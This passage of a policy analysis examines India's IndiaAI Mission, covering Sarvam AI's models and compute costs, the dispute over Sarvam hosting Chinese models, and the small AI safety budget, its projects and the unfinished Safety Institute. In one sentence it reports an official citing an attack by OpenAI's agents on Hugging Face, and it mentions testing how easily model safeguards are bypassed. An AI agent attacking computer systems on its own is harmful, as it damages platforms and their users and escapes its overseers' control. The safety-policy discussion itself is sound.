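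In February 2026 Das wrote "I was wrong". *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that he now thought Sarvam had the best Indian-language models for text-to-speech, speech-to-text, and reading text from images of documents. None of these models is a general language model. His change of mind is good evidence that Sarvam makes useful specialised products, but he did not withdraw his criticism of Sarvam-M.

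### Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B

Later that month, Sarvam launched two language models that it had trained from scratch. *Indian AI Lab Sarvam Launches Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that the smaller one has 30 billion parameters, was trained on about 16 trillion tokens of text, and can handle 32,000 tokens at a time. The larger one has 105 billion parameters and can handle 128,000 tokens. The report gives the amount of training text for the larger model only as "trillions of tokens".

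Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. A copy of Sarvam AI's technical description lists 128 "experts", or blocks of parameters, of which the model uses six for each token, plus one shared expert that it always uses. If these 129 experts hold nearly all of the 30 billion parameters, the seven in use have about 1.6 billion, and the other parts that every token passes through bring the total to perhaps 2 billion.

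A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 2 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1% of what Sarvam's GPU allotment could supply in theory, though the larger model would have needed more.

Sarvam presented the 30B model as a rival to Google's Gemma 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the 105B model as a rival to GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The published comparisons are Sarvam's own, and companies choose which tests to publish, so the results are weaker evidence than tests by an outside group. Even if they are accurate, Sarvam was competing with mid-sized models released in 2025, which Indian developers could already download for free. Any advantage would have to come from Indian languages. Sarvam says it trained the 105B model on a large amount of text in those languages.

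Sarvam says it trained both of the 2026 models on the mission's GPUs. It probably did not train Sarvam-M on them. Krishnan later described the 105B model and "a few other models" as the first results of the mission's support, and Sarvam-M had come out nine months earlier. It is therefore a mistake to judge the mission's spending by Sarvam-M's download count.

Raghavan said in February that Sarvam had spent about $25–30 million on its models, according to Business Today (2026). That is close to the full cost of its GPU allotment, and low by the standards of frontier laboratories. He also complained that large technology companies were dumping free models on India, and asked the central and state governments to be a "buyer of first resort". Sarvam needs usage data to improve its models and revenue to pay for them, but guaranteed government orders could make it hard to tell whether anyone else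 wants the product.

Other funded builders have released less than Sarvam. *From Proposals to Products*, by the think tank IMPRI, counts three publicly launched models from the mission's 20 selected proposals by February 2026, about 10 months after the first companies were chosen. It calls this strong progress. ThePrint reports that BharatGen, another funded builder, also released a series of models that month, and that both it and Sarvam hoped to export to developing countries that favour neither American nor Chinese AI.

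### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026, the same week as Raghavan's "digital colony" warning, Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models. Its new service, Token Factory, lets developers use several models through one programming interface and pay by the token. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), the catalogue includes Sarvam-105B, Google's Gemma 4 and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. All the models run on GPUs in India.

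Critics online accused Sarvam of abandoning the cause that had won it public support. Kumar answered that building models is expensive and selling tokens helps pay for it. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Sarvam was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kumar put India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day. If that means three trillion, a single Chinese model on Sarvam's platform handles the equivalent of 15% of it.

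Krishnan defended the company on 25 November, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said that he saw no misuse of the mission's support, that AI companies need revenue, and that government departments also use open-weight models to keep their data in India. He based his conclusion partly on "what Sarvam has told us". The founders claim that private money paid for the service's GPUs. The mission could check this with its own GPU providers, which bill by the hour.

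Raghavan's argument that Token Factory protects Indian data is only partly convincing. Running a Chinese model in India avoids sending prompts to servers in China, but data can leak from a data centre in any country. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell stolen prompts and AI responses, some containing passwords and details of banks' internal networks, for about $1,000 a terabyte. They say India has no mature security standard for companies that run AI models for others.

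They also think critics focus too much on whether Sarvam behaved properly, and should ask why government policy pushed it towards this business. Sarvam's choice weakens its case for sovereign models. If Chinese open-weight models are safe and useful enough to sell to Indian businesses, India can get much of the benefit of sovereignty by hosting them. Sarvam can reply that its customers depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish new models, and that the revenue helps it prepare for when they stop.

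### The trillion-parameter model and the state's stake

Krishnan said the mission is still supporting Sarvam as it works towards a model with a trillion parameters. In February, Raghavan said that sovereignty "matters much more in AI than building the biggest models". A trillion parameters is large but no longer unusual, since Moonshot AI released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025.

Computing power need not be the main obstacle. If the new model used the same share of its parameters for each token as Sarvam-30B's experts do, and trained on the same amount of text, training it would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of what Sarvam's original allotment could supply in theory. Better data and training methods would probably improve the model more than extra parameters would.

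Free Press Journal reported that the government also planned to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam alongside a $300 million funding round. Whether that is a good deal depends on how much the state paid. PIB describes the full ₹246.72 crore as support for Sarvam, but Kumar refers to a 40% discount on computing. At a 40% discount, the subsidy would be about $10 million, less than the stake's value on paper.

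The stake would also give the government a conflict of interest. It already funds Sarvam, may steer customers towards it, and has just cleared it of misusing public support. As a shareholder, it would gain financially from being lenient.

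## How much goes to AI safety

The mission has allotted ₹20.46 crore over five years to its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, about $2.5 million at the exchange rate of early 2024. It has allotted 223 times as much to compute. Sarvam's GPU bill came to about ₹1.37 crore a day, so 15 days of computing for this one company cost about as much as the five-year safety budget.

₹20.46 crore is probably too little to pay for the safety work that the government says it wants. The ratio alone doesn't prove this, because researchers are much cheaper than thousands of GPUs.

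### The 13 projects

IndiaAI chooses safety projects through open calls for proposals. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025) lists eight from the first round, and the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) adds five from the second. Public engineering institutes such as the IITs lead most of these projects, some in partnership with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Center (TEC).

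| Subject | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Making generative models forget chosen data (machine unlearning) | IIT Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| Bias in healthcare systems | NIT Raipur |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC |
| Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, TEC |
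| Participatory auditing of algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| Transparency and risk assessment for LLMs | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC |
| Deepfake detection and governance | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Detecting faked video, audio and signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
| Detecting faked voices in real time | IIT Kharagpur |
| Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
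| Penetration testing of LLMs (attacking them to find weaknesses) | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

Neither list gives the size of the grants. If the 13 projects split the pillar's whole budget equally, each would get ₹1.57 crore, or about $190,000. The actual average must be lower if the pillar also pays for anything else.

Four of the projects deal with bias or fairness and three with deepfakes, which are already a problem in India. None of the titles mentions dangers specific to the most capable models, such as AI agents attacking computer systems on their own. Yet in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, used such dangers to argue for regulation and guardrails. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform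 for sharing AI models.

The 13 projects have no known published results, though some of the work may still be in progress. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of tests for comparing models. His own institute is involved in two of the projects. One of them, on gender bias in agriculture, is supposed to produce a benchmark, so his complaint may soon be out of date.

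The mission has funded few projects despite having plenty of applicants. The second call, which opened in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals, and a committee took until the following October to pick five. A year later Shrivastava still gave the total as 13. Many of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but funding even 40 of them at ₹1.57 crore each would have cost about ₹63 crore, or 1.4% of the compute pillar.

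### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In early 2025 the government announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is meant to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines, run training and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. It uses a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central hub divides the work among universities, companies and other partners, and each partner sets up its own Safety Institute "cell" to do its share. IndiaAI opened a call for partners on 9 May 2025 and, after an extension, closed it on 9 July.

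It is unclear how far the institute has been set up. IndiaAI described it in its call as already "established", but in October 2026 Shrivastava said the mission would add safety projects after the institute was formally constituted, which implies that it had not yet been. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had argued that if India waits, other countries will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

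The institute doesn't appear to have a budget of its own either. MeitY's breakdown of the mission's outlay has no line for it, and IndiaAI describes it as part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, so it presumably shares the ₹20.46 crore with the 13 projects unless MeitY has found money elsewhere. Even if the institute got the pillar's whole budget and divided it among only 20 partners, each cell would have about ₹20 lakh (₹2 million, or $25,000) a year, hardly enough to hire a team. IndiaAI's call offers grants but doesn't specify amounts or staff numbers.

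In February, Shruti Rajagopalan's *India's AI Wedding Buffet* (2026) said the institute's testing benchmarks were "not yet operational". Rajagopalan leads the Indian economy programme at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, and generally supports the government's light regulation of AI. In March, the government's own magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute's tools and frameworks as still under development. No evaluation of an AI model by the institute has come to light since.

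Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests the newest models. According to Webindia123's *Build machines that serve us* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that Britain had secured access to them for safety testing, and that the institute was looking for risks and assessing their safeguards. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million, about 50 times India's five-year safety allotment.

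That figure leaves out what Britain has spent on its institute since the start. The British institute also concentrates on severe risks from frontier models, while India's has a broader remit that includes fairness, training and guidelines for local conditions. A broader remit is a reason for a bigger budget, but Indian salaries are lower, and an institute that doesn't test frontier models needs less computing power.

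### What critics want

The critics mostly ask for institutions and standards rather than a particular sum. Vatsa calls for Indian benchmarks, and the Hindustan Times article calls for a working institute. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, whom Sahdev cites, complains more broadly that the pillars other than compute seem to get little funding attention. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise found that money for governance frameworks remained limited. The Takshashila Institution counted 11 mentions of AI in the February 2026 budget speech, all about using it in fields such as farming and education.

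In November 2026, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan pointed to a more specific gap in the security of inference providers, the companies that run AI models for others. Indian organisations, including regulated ones, increasingly send these providers sensitive information, so a bank's security, for example, depends partly on its provider's. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a report by Dragos, a cybersecurity company, which raised concerns that some providers lose customers' data or keep it after promising not to. They argue that India lacks both a mature security standard for these providers and a developed domestic market of products for checking them independently, and they ask why hundreds of startups aren't trying to fill the gap.

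One likely reason is the lack of a standard, which leaves startups with nothing to certify against and providers with little reason to pay for an inspection. Writing a standard costs far less than a GPU cluster. The government could create the first customers for inspections by requiring an independent check of any AI provider that sells to its departments or receives the mission's subsidy. A lack of money therefore explains this problem less than it explains the shortage of research projects.

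### Defences of the small allotment

Safety research costs less than training models, and the mission could reduce the cost further. Once its planned five-year GPU purchase begins, the mission could give safety researchers the hours it has paid for that nobody else wants. It would also need to pay people to do the research.

Another defence is that other budgets pay for some AI safety work. In its answer to Parliament, MeitY mentions an Application Development pillar hackathon to build AI that sorts citizens' reports of cybercrime. It also describes a centre at IIT Kanpur, funded by the Department of Science and Technology, that makes malware-detection software. These projects use AI to improve security, but they don't test whether AI systems are themselves safe.

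Counting money from outside the mission would not improve the ratio much. The same answer lists ₹235.16 crore for BharatGen's models, from the same department's programme, which is more than 11 times the amount for the safety pillar. A better example for the defenders is the work regulators do without drawing on that pillar. In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published a detailed report on AI risks in finance. Rajagopalan considers the report the template for much of the later national policy.

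Defenders can also say that Indian models are too far behind the frontier to be very dangerous. That may be true, but Indians use foreign models on a very large scale, including the Chinese models that Sarvam serves. The government also wants frontier models for its own security work. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported in July that the government was seeking access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding security flaws, to test critical digital infrastructure. Britain, too, tests models that mostly come from American companies.

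India could test a foreign company's restricted models before release only if the company agreed, and a small institute with no testing record is in a weak position to get that agreement. But India can download and test Chinese open-weight models, which Indian businesses already use, without anyone's permission. Testing how these models behave in Hindi or Tamil, or how easily users can get around their safeguards in those languages, would cost little and be useful well beyond India.

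### The governance guidelines

The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 offer a different justification for spending little. They rely on existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the data-protection law, industry regulators, and technical standards. Rajagopalan defends this approach, arguing that a developing country shouldn't copy foreign regulation before it understands the harms or can enforce the rules. Rajagopalan thinks regulators should first collect reports of what goes wrong and then write narrower rules.

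This is a reasonable argument against a broad AI law, but it does little to justify a tiny safety budget. A government that waits to learn from failures needs someone to record and study them, and Rajagopalan found in February that the planned national incident database wasn't running either. Binding deepfake rules that took effect the same month require platforms to label synthetic content, use automated detection tools and take down flagged deepfakes within three hours. Rajagopalan points out that no tool can yet tell synthetic content from real at the scale and accuracy these rules require. The mission's three deepfake projects address this problem, but IndiaAI selected them only four months before the rules took effect.

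The government has since moved towards regulation. In December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha that India didn't need a single law covering AI at that stage. By July 2026 MeitY's Krishnan wanted "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said on 23 October that AI's risks now justified a law.

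Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper on safety within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that he expected industry to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. In the same speech he announced that the first tender in the five-year GPU purchase would be for 5,000 chips. By 6 December the consultation paper was late, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

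Even if safety is left mainly to companies, public spending is still needed because someone outside a company has to check its claims. A law would add to the cost, since regulators would need people who can test models and investigate incidents. The ₹20.46 crore dates from 2024, when the government wasn't planning for a law or for models like Mythos.

### Safety tests of the mission's own models

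The mission has the most influence over the models it pays for, but no published safety evaluation of Sarvam's 30B and 105B models or of BharatGen's models has been found. This doesn't show that the models went untested, since the companies may have run tests privately or published the results somewhere obscure.

It is also unclear whether the funding requires such tests. In its summary of the call for model proposals, MeitY asks for Indian data and attention to Indian problems but doesn't mention safety evaluation. The contracts with individual companies may include conditions that the short summary leaves out.

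If they don't, the mission could require developers to publish a safety evaluation with each model it funds. Setting aside 1% of Sarvam's GPU bill for this would provide about ₹2.5 crore, more than the average safety project could receive from the pillar. The requirement would also give the Safety Institute immediate work, since it could choose the tests and check the results.
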